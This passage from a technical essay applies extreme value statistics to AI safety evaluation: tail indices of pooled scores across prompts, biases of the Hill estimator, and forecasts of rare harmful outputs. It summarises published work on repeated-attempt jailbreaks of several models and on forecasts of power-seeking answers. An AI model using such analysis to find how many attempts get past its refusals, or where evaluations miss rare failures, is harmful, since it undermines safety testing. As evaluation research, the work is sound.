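The reciprocal of θ_K is the average number of exceedances among prompts that have at least one. With one completion per prompt, θ_K is 1. If a prompt's completions are all identical, as with greedy decoding, q is either 0 or 1 and θ_K is 1/K. Leadbetter gives an example that matches this case with K = 2, a series that lists each independent value twice and starts at random on the first or second copy. Its extremal index is 1/2. The random start fixes the position of every later pair, so the series fails condition D, which is therefore sufficient for the theorem but not necessary.

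In Example A, 10% of scores exceed 9, since 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1. With K = 100, prompts average ten exceedances each, but only 43.3% of prompts have any. The block index is therefore 0.433/10, or about 0.04, and the prompts with any exceedances average 23.

As the threshold rises, the index approaches a simple limit. For large u, the density of q is close to 1/(uq), so E[q] is close to 1/u. The probability that a prompt has an exceedance is close to

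(1/u) ∫ [1 − (1 − q)^K]/q dq = (1/u) · (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K), with the integral from 0 to 1

The extremal index θ_K approaches (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K)/K, which is 0.052 for K = 100. For the maximum, 100 scores from one prompt are therefore equivalent to about 5.19 independent draws, and the scores from 50 prompts are equivalent to about 259. The median maximum of the 5,000 scores is about 374, compared with about 7,200 for 5,000 independent draws.

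Positive indices are possible here because the dependence has a limited range. Buriticá and colleagues' theorem for the block index requires an anti-clustering condition, under which the chance of another exceedance far away in the same block must become negligible after the first. In a file that lists completions prompt by prompt, any two completions K or more places apart belong to different prompts. When one prompt supplies the entire sample, a distant exceedance remains as likely as a near one.

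These clusters resemble spells of extremes in a time series, and methods for clustered time series would be reasonable for someone who had the scores in prompt order but not the prompts. But an evaluator knows which completions share a prompt and so doesn't need to choose a run length. Dividing the number of prompts that have an exceedance by the total number of exceedances estimates θ_K directly.

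The evaluator also decides how large the clusters can get by choosing K, the number of completions per prompt. The extremal index θ_K depends on this choice, whereas a river's extremal index is a property of the river. In Example A, the limit of θ_K at high thresholds is 1 for K = 1, 0.052 for K = 100 and about 0.001 for K = 10,000. An index estimated at one K therefore doesn't apply to an evaluation with a different K, even if the model and the population of prompts are the same.

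### The order of the file

The runs estimator depends on the order of the observations, and a file of completions can be ordered in many ways. We return to Example A, with 100 completions per prompt and a threshold of 9, and apply the estimator to two versions of the same file, using a run length of one.

In the first version, the file lists all completions of one prompt, then all completions of the next. Two completions of a random prompt both exceed 9 with probability E[e^(−18λ)] = 1/19. If the first exceeds 9, the second also does with probability (1/19)/(1/10) = 0.526 and stays below 9 with probability 0.474. One completion in 100 is the last for its prompt, so the next line belongs to a new prompt and stays below 9 with probability 0.9. The estimator therefore gives 0.99 × 0.474 + 0.01 × 0.9, or about 0.48.

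The second version of the file has the same scores, and so the same maximum, but it lists the first completion of every prompt, then the second completion of every prompt, and so on. Neighbouring lines always come from different prompts, so the line after an exceedance is below 9 with probability 0.9, and the estimator gives about 0.90.

| Estimate of the index | Stored prompt by prompt | Prompts alternate |
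|---|---|---|
| Runs estimator, run length 1 | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Runs estimator, run length 10 | 0.09 | 0.35 |
| Prompts with an exceedance, divided by exceedances | 0.04 | 0.04 |

These values are for a large number of prompts, and estimates from a sample of 50 would scatter around them. The figures for alternating prompts, 0.90 and 0.35, are what independent scores would give, since 0.9^10 is about 0.35. An analyst who saw only the second file would find no sign of clustering. Shuffling the file at random hides the clustering almost as well. With 50 prompts and a run length of one, the estimate after shuffling is about 0.89.

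A longer run length brings the estimate for the first file closer to 0.04, but it also lowers the estimate for independent scores, so it can't separate the two effects at this threshold. With a higher threshold, the estimate for independent scores would fall less, but the order of the file would be no more meaningful.

Lebedev (2020), in *Extremal Indices in the Series Scheme and their Applications*, points to a similar difficulty with the lifetimes of components in a complex system. It is unclear how, or whether, the components can be numbered to form a stationary sequence. Lebedev's definitions avoid the problem by comparing the maximum of a whole group with the maximum of independent variables, so the order within the group doesn't matter. For completions, the prompt labels provide the groups. The last row of the table depends only on those labels, so it is the same for both files.

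## How differences between prompts shape the pooled tail

A pooled sample can have a heavy tail even if no prompt in it does. The probability that a randomly chosen completion scores above x is the average, over prompts, of each prompt's own probability of exceeding x:

P(X > x) = E[P(X > x | θ)] = ∫ P(X > x | θ) dG(θ)

This identity holds for any mixing distribution G and any number of completions per prompt, because it concerns one completion at a time. Dependence between completions therefore does not affect the pooled tail itself.

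### Thin tails that average to a power law

In Example A, where both the scores and the rates λ are exponential, the pooled tail is

P(X > x) = ∫ e^(−λx) · e^(−λ) dλ = 1/(1 + x), with the integral from 0 to infinity

For large x, the pooled tail probability is close to 1/x, a power law with tail index 1, even though every prompt has an exponential tail. A completion from a prompt with λ = 1 scores above 100 with probability e^(−100), or about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, while about one in 101 completions in the whole pool scores that high.

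The index depends on how common very low rates are. Suppose λ has a gamma distribution with shape a, whose density is proportional to λ^(a−1) e^(−λ). Example A is the case a = 1. The same integral now gives

P(X > x) = 1/(1 + x)^a

so the tail index is a. With a = 1, about one prompt in 100 has a rate below 0.01. With a = 3, only about one in six million does, and the pooled tail is much thinner.

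The rest of the mixing distribution hardly affects the index, as a parallel result about repeated attempts at a task shows. If a model solves a problem with probability s on each attempt, k attempts all fail with probability (1 − s)^k, which falls exponentially in k. Yet the average failure rate over a benchmark often falls only as a power of k. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, proved that, under mild conditions, this average falls as k^(−b) exactly when the density of s across problems behaves like s^(b−1) near zero. The number of attempts k corresponds to the score x, and s to the rate λ.

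Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on 128 mathematics problems and on 159 harmful prompts that attackers had repeatedly tried to get models to answer. The decline was exponential on each problem and each prompt, while most of the averages followed a power law. The exception was Llama 3 8B Instruct, which attackers got to answer every prompt within the permitted number of attempts. It therefore had no prompts with s small enough to produce a power law, and its average fell faster than any power. Similarly, if no prompt in Example A had a rate below 0.1, the pooled tail would fall at least as fast as e^(−0.1x).

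### Which prompts produce the high scores

Bayes' rule gives the distribution of the rate behind a high score. The density of λ, given a score above x, is proportional to the probability of such a score times the original density:

e^(−λx) · e^(−λ) = e^(−(1+x)λ)

This is again an exponential density, but with mean 1/(1 + x) instead of 1. Higher scores therefore tend to come from prompts with lower rates. Prompts with λ below 0.1 make up 9.5% of the population, but they produce 63% of the scores above 9 and more than 99.99% of those above 99. A sample of 50 prompts has about five of them. The Hill estimator uses only the top scores, so in this example it relies mostly on a few prompts.

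In other populations, the riskiest prompts never account for this much of the pooled tail. Their share depends on whether the heavy tail comes from differences between prompts or is already present within each one.

### A heavy-tailed scale across prompts

We can write a score as X = R·W, where R is the prompt's scale, shared by all its completions, and W is noise drawn separately for each completion from the same distribution. In Example A, R = 1/λ and W is exponential with mean 1.

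A result known as Breiman's lemma, after the statistician Leo Breiman, covers populations in which R has the heavier tail. Suppose R has a power-law tail with index α, and W has a finite moment of slightly higher order, so that E[W^(α+ε)] is finite for some ε > 0. For large x,

P(RW > x) ≈ E[W^α] · P(R > x)

If the noise is fixed at w, the score exceeds x when R exceeds x/w. Under the power law, this is w^α times as likely as R exceeding x. Averaging over w gives the factor E[W^α]. The moment condition keeps rare, very large values of the noise from dominating that average.

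In Example A, R exceeds r when λ is below 1/r. The probability of this is close to 1/r, and E[W] = 1, so the lemma gives 1/x, which matches the exact tail. The lemma also works with normal noise instead of exponential noise. *Simple models for multivariate regular variations and the Hüsler-Reiss Pareto distribution* (2017) illustrates this with the Student distribution, which arises when a heavy-tailed random scale multiplies thin-tailed normal noise.

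In such a population, the Hill estimator measures how the scales vary across prompts and does not describe the tail of any single prompt. *Distinguishing subsampled power laws from other heavy-tailed distributions* (2024) notes that, at a fixed threshold u, the estimator converges to the expected log excess over u as independent data accumulate. A pooled sample has the same limit as the number of prompts grows. In Example A, this limit is (1 + u)·ln(1 + 1/u). If we use the top 4% of scores, u is 24 and the limit is 1.02, close to the true γ of 1.

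*Extreme value estimation for heterogeneous data* (Einmahl and He, 2023) gives a real example from finance. The losses of different US stocks follow a power law, and the paper attributes this largely to differences in volatility between the stocks.

### Heavy tails within prompts

Breiman's lemma also applies with R and W exchanged. If W has a power-law tail with index α and the scales vary little enough that E[R^(α+ε)] is finite for some ε > 0, then P(X > x) ≈ E[R^α] · P(W > x) for large x. The pool therefore has the same tail index as the individual prompts, and the differences in scale change only the constant E[R^α].

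For example, let W have a Pareto distribution with index 2, so that P(W > w) = 1/w² for w above 1, and let half the prompts have scale 1 and the other half scale 3. For x above 3, the pooled tail is

P(X > x) = ½ · 1/x² + ½ · 9/x² = 5/x²

The Hill estimator approaches γ = 1/2, which is correct for the pool and for every prompt in it. The prompts with scale 3 produce 90% of the scores above any such x, so raising the threshold further does not change their share.

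It is impossible to tell from the pooled scores alone whether a heavy tail comes from differences between prompts. If every prompt had the same tail 1/(1 + x), the pool would have the same distribution as in Example A, and the Hill estimator would approach the same value. But the two populations pose very different risks to someone who plans to use a single prompt many times.

In the borderline case between these two situations, R and W have the same index. If both are Pareto with index α, the pooled tail is x^(−α)(1 + α ln x). The tail index is still α, but the logarithm makes the Hill estimator converge slowly. For α = 1 and the top 4% of scores, the estimator approaches 1.17 instead of 1. The usual form of Breiman's lemma does not apply here because E[W^α] is infinite. *Asymptotics of randomly weighted sums without moment conditions of random weights* (2026) proves an extension of the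 lemma that does not require this moment to be finite.

### Different tail indices

Prompts can also differ in their tail index. *Extreme Value Inference for Heterogeneous Power Law Data* (Einmahl and He, 2023) shows that when independent observations have different distributions, the Hill estimator estimates the tail index of their average distribution, not the average of their indices. In one of the paper's examples, the observations' tail indices are spread between 1 and 2, and the average distribution has index 1. The smallest index determines the index of the average because its power law falls most slowly.

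It can win too late to matter in a sample of realistic size. Suppose 2% of prompts have Pareto scores with index 1.5 and the other 98% have Pareto scores with index 3, all starting at 1. The pooled tail is

P(X > x) = 0.02·x^(−1.5) + 0.98·x^(−3)

The two terms are equal when x^1.5 = 49, or x ≈ 13.4. Above that level the heavier-tailed prompts produce most of the scores, but a sample of 5,000 completions has only about 4 scores that high.

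At any threshold, the Hill estimator approaches a weighted average of the two values of γ, 2/3 and 1/3. Each group's weight is its share of the scores above the threshold.

| Expected scores above the threshold, out of 5,000 | Threshold | Share from the heavier-tailed 2% | Tail index from the Hill estimator's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3.0 | 10% | 2.74 |
| 50 | 4.9 | 18% | 2.54 |
| 4 | 13.4 | 50% | 2.00 |
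| 0.005 | 738 | 99.8% | 1.50 |

An evaluator who uses the top 200 scores would expect to estimate an index of about 2.74. Extending a power law with that index gives a probability of 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ for a score above 100. The true probability is 2.1 × 10⁻⁵, almost eight times higher. For a score above 1,000, the estimate is too low by a factor of about 127. Using fewer scores reduces this bias, but no choice of k leaves enough data above 13.4 for a reliable estimate.

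The error in this example comes only from the threshold, because the example assumes the evaluator knows the pooled distribution apart from sampling noise. In practice, a sample of 50 prompts would include none from the heavier-tailed group with probability 0.98^50, or about 0.36. *Pareto models for risk management* (2019) warns more generally that when a tail is only approximately Pareto, the Hill estimator can remain biased even in very large samples, and it calls the estimator dangerous to use for such distributions.

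### A second high score from the same prompt

The within-prompt tail dependence separates populations that have the same pooled tail. Let χ(x) be the probability that a second completion of a prompt scores above x, given that the first did, and let χ be its limit as x rises. Since completions are independent given the prompt,

χ(x) = E[P(X > x | θ)²] / E[P(X > x | θ)]

With gamma-distributed rates, the probability that one completion scores above x is 1/(1 + x)^a. Two completions both do so with probability E[e^(−2λx)], which is 1/(1 + 2x)^a. Therefore

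χ(x) = [(1 + x)/(1 + 2x)]^a → 2^(−a)

In Example A the limit is 1/2. If one completion exceeds a high level, a second completion of the same prompt has about an even chance of exceeding it too, however high the level is. The limit is 1/4 for a = 2 and 1/8 for a = 3, so χ is smaller when very low rates are rarer.

Engelke, Opitz and Wadsworth (2018), in *Extremal dependence of random scale constructions*, derived the general result for pairs of variables that share a random scale. If the scale has tail index α and the noise satisfies the moment condition in Breiman's lemma, then for positive, identically distributed noise

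χ = E[min(W₁, W₂)^α] / E[W^α]

Both scores exceed x exactly when the smaller one, R·min(W₁, W₂), does, so applying the lemma to the smaller score gives the numerator. With exponential noise, the smaller of two draws has the same distribution as half a single draw, which again gives 2^(−α). If the noise is constant, as with greedy decoding, both completions have the same score and χ = 1.

If the heavy tail lies within prompts, χ is zero, because two completions of the same prompt both reach an extreme level only if the noise is extreme in both. In the example with scales 1 and 3, the probability that both scores exceed x is 41/x⁴, so χ(x) = 8.2/x², which is always 1.64 times the pooled probability 5/x². The ratio is above 1 because a high score makes it more likely that the prompt is risky, but χ(x) still falls to zero because even a risky prompt rarely produces a second score that high.

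How quickly χ(x) falls depends on the tail of the scales. Engelke and colleagues describe the rate with a second coefficient. If the noise has index 2 and the scales have index 3, the probability that two scores both exceed a level is roughly q^1.5, where q is the pooled probability of exceeding it. At q = 0.0001, if one score exceeds the level, the probability that a second does too is on the order of 0.01. This is about a hundred times what independence would give, even though χ(x) tends to zero. If the scales' index were above 4, the joint probability would be on the order of q², as it is for independent scores.

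The table compares χ(x) at the levels that 1% and 0.01% of pooled scores exceed. If the scores were independent, the entries would be 0.01 and 0.0001.

| Population of prompts | χ(x) at the 1% level | χ(x) at the 0.01% level | Limit χ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| Scale and noise both Pareto with index 1 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 2% of prompts with index 1.5, 98% with index 3 | 0.023 | 0.0035 | 0 |
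| Scales 1 and 3, noise Pareto with index 2 | 0.016 | 0.00016 | 0 |

For the kind of population in the second row, Engelke and colleagues find χ = 0, but χ(x) falls so slowly that a sample of ordinary size could not distinguish this population from one with a small positive limit. In practice, the value of χ(x) at the threshold in use matters more than the limit.

Einmahl and He derive the same quantity in a different way, call it a "spurious tail dependence" coefficient, and show how to estimate it from two independent copies of the data. An evaluator can apply the method by sampling two completions for each prompt in a large set, ranking the first completions and the second completions separately, and counting the prompts that appear in the top k of both lists. The estimate is this count divided by k. With 5,000 prompts from Example A and k = 200, about 102 prompts should appear in both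 lists, compared with about 8 if all prompts had the same tail.

Einmahl and He found that a positive coefficient makes the Hill estimator more precise. However, each unit in their setting contributes only one observation, so the result does not apply to samples with many completions per prompt.

### Is a tail produced by mixing spurious?

Researchers in other fields have long been suspicious of power laws that arise from averaging. Psychologists have debated whether forgetting and learning follow a power curve or an exponential one. *On the time course of short-term forgetting*, a study of memory in the sense of balance, fitted both curves. The power curve's error was on average 31% larger than the exponential's for individual participants, but the difference was negligible in a single fit to all 921 data points. The paper also cites an analysis of 475 people learning new skills, in which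 the exponential fitted more than 80% of the individual cases better, although averaging favoured the power curve.

In neuroscience, too, a power law alone does not establish that a network of neurons is at a critical point, although researchers have taken power laws as a sign of one. *Can a time varying external drive give rise to apparent criticality in neural systems?* derives a distribution of rates for which exponentially distributed durations combine into a power law.

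These objections are sound when someone uses the pooled curve to describe an individual person or the mechanism of a network. An evaluator who took the pooled tail of Example A as evidence that individual prompts have power-law tails would make the same mistake. But the pooled tail does give the exact probability of a high score from a newly drawn prompt. If a million users each send one new prompt from the population in Example A, about 1,000 of the answers will have scores above 999. If scores measure money lost, those losses occur regardless of what process produced their distribution.

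The pooled tail gives the wrong probabilities for further completions of one known prompt, and they can be too low or too high. A completion of a prompt with λ = 0.1 scores above 9 with probability 0.41, compared with 0.1 for the pool. For thresholds above about 36, the pooled probability is higher. Each completion of this prompt scores above 999 with probability e^(−99.9), so a million completions would almost certainly include no score that high.

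In practice the evaluator does not know λ and has to learn it from the prompt's scores. Suppose K completions of a prompt from Example A have scores that add up to S. By Bayes' rule, λ then has a gamma distribution with shape K + 1, and the next completion scores above x with probability

[(1 + S)/(1 + S + x)]^(K+1)

With K = 0, this is the pooled tail, 1/(1 + x). Each observed completion raises the tail index of the prediction by one, so the forecast gradually shifts from an unknown prompt to a particular one. After 100 completions of one prompt with an average score of 1, the probability that its next completion scores above 20 is about 10⁻⁸, while for a completion of a new prompt it is still 1/21, or about 0.05.

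The target could instead be further completions of the 50 prompts already in the sample. The tail is then the average of 50 known exponentials, which is not a power law. Far enough out, it depends only on the lowest rate among the 50. If that rate is 0.02, its average value in samples of this size, the probability of a score above 1,000 is about 4 × 10⁻¹¹ for these prompts, compared with 0.001 for a new prompt. At this level, almost all of the risk from new prompts comes from those riskier than any of the 50.

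A plot of the scores may not reveal the change. *Obstructive Sleep Apnea Alters Sleep Stage Transition Dynamics* examined how long people stay awake when they wake during the night. On logarithmic axes, the durations formed the straight line expected of a power law, but a mixture of only three exponentials also fitted them well. A straight line in a plot of scores for completions from a few prompts is similarly weak evidence about scores beyond the data.

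The same caution applies to the power laws in repeated attempts. A fixed benchmark has a finite number of problems, so if the model has some positive probability of solving each one, the average failure rate must eventually fall exponentially as attempts increase, at a rate set by the hardest problem. A power law can still describe the failure rate over the range of attempts tested, or for an unlimited supply of new problems.

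Published methods for estimating rare failures differ in what they estimate. Jones and colleagues forecast how a model will behave on new queries, which they assume come from the same distribution as the evaluation queries. One of their measures, the worst-query risk, is the largest per-prompt failure probability among n new queries. Another, the aggregate risk, is the probability of at least one failure when the model answers each of the n queries once. To test their worst-query risk forecasts, they split large batches of generated queries into evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and separate deployment sets of 10,000 to 90,000.

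Angell and colleagues first estimate, for each query, the probability that a completion of that exact text will be a failure. They draw answers from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and weight each one by how much more or less likely the original model was to produce it. This matched the estimates from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers. They then use extreme value theory to forecast average and worst-case risk on unseen queries from the estimates for an evaluation set.

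The saving in samples applies to the first task, since it adds no new queries to the evaluation set. An extrapolated probability is therefore ambiguous until the evaluator states whether it refers to new prompts, the prompts already tested, or one particular prompt.

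## What the distribution of failure probabilities determines

Failure data consist of zeros and ones, so a pooled sample has no tail for the Hill estimator to measure. But the failure probability p varies across prompts, and its distribution can have a tail. The average of p is the chance that one completion of a new prompt fails. An evaluator needs more than this average to estimate how often one prompt will fail in thousands of uses, or how risky the worst of a million prompts is.

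### Two populations with the same average

In Example B, one prompt in 100 fails with probability p = 0.1 and the rest never fail. In a second population, every prompt has p = 0.001. The average p is 0.001 in both, so an evaluator who samples 1,000 completions should expect one failure in either population, however the completions are divided among prompts. The chance of seeing at least one failure can still differ between the two populations.

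| How the evaluator spends 1,000 completions | Chance of a failure if every p = 0.001 | Chance of a failure in Example B |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 prompts, 1 completion each | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 100 prompts, 10 completions each | 0.63 | 0.48 |
| 10 prompts, 100 completions each | 0.63 | 0.10 |
| 1 prompt, 1,000 completions | 0.63 | 0.01 |

With m prompts and K completions of each, the chance of no failure is (E[(1 − p)^K])^m. If K = 1, this is (1 − E[p])^m, which depends only on the average failure probability. For larger K, the average of (1 − p)^K is at least (1 − E[p])^K, so for a given average, differences between prompts can only raise the chance of no failure.

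The first row applies to a service whose users each send a different prompt once. Its chance of at least one failure depends only on the average of p, but that average can depend on very rare prompts. If one prompt in 100,000 always fails and the others never do, the average is 0.00001, and an evaluation with 1,000 prompts has a 99% chance of including none of the prompts that fail. The last row applies to someone who sends the same prompt over and over.

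### Prompts that almost never fail

The chance that k completions of a random prompt include no failure is E[(1 − p)^k]. For large k, (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−kp), which is negligible unless p is around 1/k or smaller. The average therefore depends on how common very small values of p are.

The beta distribution, which appeared earlier as the mixing distribution of Pólya's urn, makes the calculation easy. Its density is p^(a−1) (1 − p)^(b−1)/B(a, b), where the beta function B(a, b) is the constant that makes the density integrate to 1. If p follows this distribution, the number of failures among K completions of a random prompt has a beta-binomial distribution:

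P(y failures) = (K choose y) · B(a + y, b + K − y)/B(a, b)

The average failure probability is a/(a + b), and two completions of a random prompt have correlation 1/(a + b + 1). Setting y = 0 and K = k gives the chance of no failure. In terms of the gamma function Γ, which extends factorials to fractions,

E[(1 − p)^k] = [Γ(a + b)/Γ(b)] · [Γ(b + k)/Γ(a + b + k)] ≈ [Γ(a + b)/Γ(b)] · k^(−a)

The last step holds because Γ(b + k)/Γ(a + b + k) is close to k^(−a) for large k. With a = 1 and b = 8, as in the urn, the formula is exactly 8/(8 + k). About 7% of prompts therefore produce no failures in 100 completions, and about 0.08% produce none in 10,000. If every prompt had the average risk of 1/9, only about eight in a million would produce no failures in 100 completions.

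The exponent is a, which controls the density near zero, while b affects only the constant. The theorems of Schaeffer and colleagues, mentioned above, extend this to other mixing distributions and also supply the constant. Let p be the chance that an attempt gets a model to answer a harmful prompt. If the density of p is close to C·p^(a−1) near zero, then

−log(average success rate after k attempts) ≈ C·Γ(a)·k^(−a)

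When few prompts remain unanswered, the left-hand side nearly equals the share of unanswered prompts, E[(1 − p)^k]. Replacing (1 − p)^k with e^(−kp) and integrating over p gives the right-hand side. Conversely, if the left-hand side falls as A·k^(−a), the density of p near zero is close to [A/Γ(a)]·p^(a−1).

For text attacks on harmful prompts, the fitted exponents range from 0.26 for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 0.49 for GPT-4o Mini. Once the share of unanswered prompts is small, halving it takes about 15 times as many attempts for Gemini 1.5 Pro and about four times as many for GPT-4o Mini. An exponent below 1 also means that the density of p grows without limit as p approaches zero, so a large share of the prompts are very hard to get answered.

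The theorems concern the limit as p approaches zero, which no finite test can observe. A prompt whose p is well below one over the number of attempts will usually show no successes, so its p could be almost anything in that range. Schaeffer and colleagues count the prompts in this range and fit a distribution that puts the same share of prompts there. On simulated data with a known exponent, their method's relative error was about a tenth of the error from fitting a line to the curve of averages. But the method assumes that the chosen family of distributions has the right shape in the range where p is too small to measure. If the density followed p^(a−1) down to one in a million and were zero below that, a test with 10,000 attempts per prompt would look almost the same, yet the average would start to fall exponentially beyond a few million attempts.

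A power law in the averages also does not prove that prompts differ. In *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*, Levi (2024) fitted two models to the same success curves for mathematics and coding tasks. The first was a beta model. The second assumed that every task is equally hard but attempts are correlated, so that the i-th attempt counts as only i^(−κ) of an independent one, for some constant κ. Both models matched the data well at large k.

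Schaeffer and colleagues' curves for individual problems all fall exponentially, but this is weaker evidence against correlated attempts than it seems, because the usual estimate would fall almost exponentially even if the attempts were correlated. Given c successes in n attempts, it puts the chance that k attempts all fail at (n − c choose k)/(n choose k). For a given k, this depends only on n and c, and it is close to (1 − c/n)^k when k is much smaller than n. The better argument for independence is that each attempt starts afresh.

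The repeated-sampling experiment by Angell and colleagues measures the complement, 1 − E[(1 − p)^k], at k = 10,000, which is the share of requests that drew at least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples. Results for Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-3-7B were given earlier. For the other three models, the share was 99.5% (Llama-3.2-1B), 63.9% (Qwen2.5-7B) and 27.1% (Phi-4). Their greedy answers were harmful for 16.6%, 1.6% and 1.0% of requests, respectively.

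The requests that drew no harmful answer may still be unsafe. A request with p = 0.0001 produces no failures in 10,000 completions 37% of the time, and one with p = 0.00001 produces none 90% of the time. The usual 95% upper limit for p after 10,000 completions without a failure is 0.0003.

Which model fails on more prompts can also depend on the number of completions per prompt. With few completions, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer prompts than Qwen2.5-7B, but after about 1,000 it gave them to more. As a simple example, suppose model X fails half the time on 2% of prompts and never on the rest, while model Y fails with probability 0.001 on every prompt. With one completion per prompt, X fails on 1% of prompts and Y on 0.1%. With 10,000 completions per prompt, X fails at least once on 2% of prompts and Y on practically all of them.

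### The riskiest prompts

Jones and colleagues describe the upper end of the distribution, where prompts fail most often, with a function Q(n). Q(n) is the failure probability that one query in n reaches or exceeds. If 0.1% of queries have a failure probability of at least 0.02, then Q(1,000) is 0.02.

They use Q to forecast the worst-query risk and the aggregate risk, both defined above, and the behaviour frequency, which is the share of queries whose p is above some threshold τ. Their forecast of the worst-query risk is Q(n). The behaviour frequency is 1/n for the n at which Q(n) = τ. To forecast the aggregate risk, they simulate n queries, taking most of the values of p from the evaluation data and the highest ones from the extrapolated Q.

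The two populations with average 0.001 differ in worst-query risk and behaviour frequency, but not in average aggregate risk. Among 1,000 random queries, the worst-query risk is almost certainly 0.1 in Example B and is 0.001 in the other population. The behaviour frequency for τ = 0.05 is 1% in Example B and zero in the other. The aggregate risk, averaged over sets of 1,000 queries, is 0.63 in both.

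To extrapolate Q, Jones and colleagues convert each p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

The logarithms are natural. The score is −2.63 for p = 0.000001, −1.53 for p = 0.01, 0.37 for p = 0.5 and 4.60 for p = 0.99. It rises with p and can take any value, so every extrapolated score converts back into a valid probability. They take the ten highest scores in the evaluation set and use least squares to fit a straight line to the logarithm of S(ψ), the share of queries scoring above ψ:

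log S(ψ) = c − αψ

This line is a power law in disguise. Let Y = 1/(−log p), so that ψ = log Y. Then

P(Y > y) = S(log y) = e^c · y^(−α)

Y therefore has a Pareto tail with index α. If we apply the Hill estimator to Y, the log excesses are differences between scores, so γ̂, which estimates 1/α, is the average amount by which the top k scores exceed the next highest score. The least-squares line and the Hill estimator estimate the same number, and both depend on a handful of prompts.

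To get Q(n), set S(ψ) equal to 1/n, which gives −log n = c − αψ. The score that one query in n exceeds is therefore (log n + c)/α, and converting it back into a probability gives

Q(n) = exp(−(e^c · n)^(−1/α))

The paper's formula subtracts the intercept from log n instead of adding it. This appears to be a slip, since it contradicts the line the formula is derived from.

According to the formula, −log Q(n) falls as a power of n. If the fitted line gives Q(100) = 0.000001 and Q(1,000) = 0.0001, then the tenfold increase in n multiplies −log Q by 2/3, from 13.8 to 9.2. Each further tenfold increase does the same, so the forecast failure probability is 0.002 for the worst of 10,000 queries, 0.017 for the worst of 100,000 and 0.065 for the worst of a million.

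Since Y is close to 1/(1 − p) when p is close to 1, a Pareto tail for Y means that some prompts fail with probability arbitrarily close to 1. The forecast rises towards 1 as n grows. That forecast would be wrong for a population like Example B, where no prompt has p above 0.1.

Jones and colleagues justify the line with extreme value theory. The maxima of many distributions, suitably scaled, approach a Gumbel distribution, and the logarithm of a Gumbel distribution's upper tail probability is nearly linear. But some distributions with Gumbel maxima, such as the normal distribution, do not have straight tails on a logarithmic scale. One standard normal score in 100 exceeds 2.33 and one in 1,000 exceeds 3.09. A straight line through those two points predicts that one in 100,000 exceeds 4.62, but the true value is 4.26. If the scores were normal, a line fitted to the highest of them would overestimate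 the risk, and the error would grow as the line was extended.

### How accurate the forecasts were

For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, a model wrote 100,000 queries meant to draw out harmful information. In most of the tests, the researchers computed the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, or of a keyword within it given the preceding words, rather than measuring how often the answers were harmful. This takes one pass through the model and no sampling, so the probabilities have no sampling error. But a prompt that often draws out harmful answers in other words can still give the fixed sentence a tiny probability. The distribution of these probabilities may therefore have a different tail from the distribution of failure probabilities.

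In a second set of tests, the queries were system prompts, which tell a model what role to play. The failures were multiple-choice answers that showed, for instance, a preference for gaining power. The baseline in both sets, which Jones and colleagues call the log-normal method, fits a normal distribution to all the scores. The table gives average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

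| Forecast | Line through the top ten | Log-normal method |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk, fixed sentence | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency, keyword, 100 evaluation queries | 0.84 | 3.31 |
| Behaviour frequency, keyword, 1,000 evaluation queries | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Aggregate risk, fixed sentence, 1,000 evaluation queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Behaviour frequency, multiple choice | 1.05 | 4.10 |

The log-normal method got worse at forecasting the keyword frequencies when it had more data. This is probably because nearly all the data comes from ordinary queries, so adding more fits the curve more closely to those queries, with a shape that is wrong for the extremes. This result supports fitting the tail separately.

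The line's forecasts of worst-query risk had an average error of 1.7, but the errors varied widely. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by more than three powers of ten on average. Part of the error comes from the random choice of evaluation queries, at least for behaviour frequency, where averaging the forecasts from many random evaluation sets halved the error.

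The line underestimated the worst-query risk only 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal method. Jones and colleagues say that an unbiased method would do so half the time. But the exact value of Q(n) would fall below the highest of n new queries about 63% of the time, since each query has a 1/n chance of exceeding it. The fitted lines are therefore biased upwards by more than a comparison with 50% would show. Jones and colleagues also found that their forecasts tended to be too high when they used them to choose between two models for writing attack queries, and more so the further they extrapolated. This would be expected if the true curve bends downwards. In safety work, overestimating risk is less dangerous than underestimating it.

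One smaller test came closer to measuring the failure probability. The researchers sampled 100 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 queries, or 500 per query where harmful answers were too rare, and counted the answers that contained the keyword. The forecasts of worst-query risk had an average absolute error of 0.17 according to the main text and 0.12 according to the appendix. Using the highest rate in the evaluation set as the forecast gave an error of 0.29. In the cases where no evaluation query had a rate above 0.5 but some later query did, 75% of the forecasts were above 0.5.

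These tests extrapolated to at most about 1,000 times the number of queries in the evaluation set, whereas real traffic can run to billions of queries. They also drew the evaluation and deployment queries from the same source, so they do not cover attackers who adapt their queries to the model. Angell and colleagues use the observed distribution of query risks instead of assuming a straight line. If F(τ) is the share of evaluation queries with risk at most τ, they forecast the chance that at least one of n new queries has risk above τ as 1 − F(τ)^n. For any τ above the highest risk in the evaluation set, F(τ) is 1 and the forecast is zero, so the method cannot estimate the chance of encountering prompts worse than those already tested.

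### What finite counts hide

An evaluator who samples completions sees counts rather than values of p. With K completions of each prompt, the share of prompts with y failures estimates

(K choose y) · E[p^y (1 − p)^(K−y)]

Multiplying out the brackets leaves powers of p no higher than K, so the counts depend on the mixing distribution only through its first K moments, E[p], E[p²], …, E[p^K]. With one completion per prompt, the evaluator can learn only the average of p, however many prompts there are. With two, the evaluator can also learn E[p²], and hence the variance.

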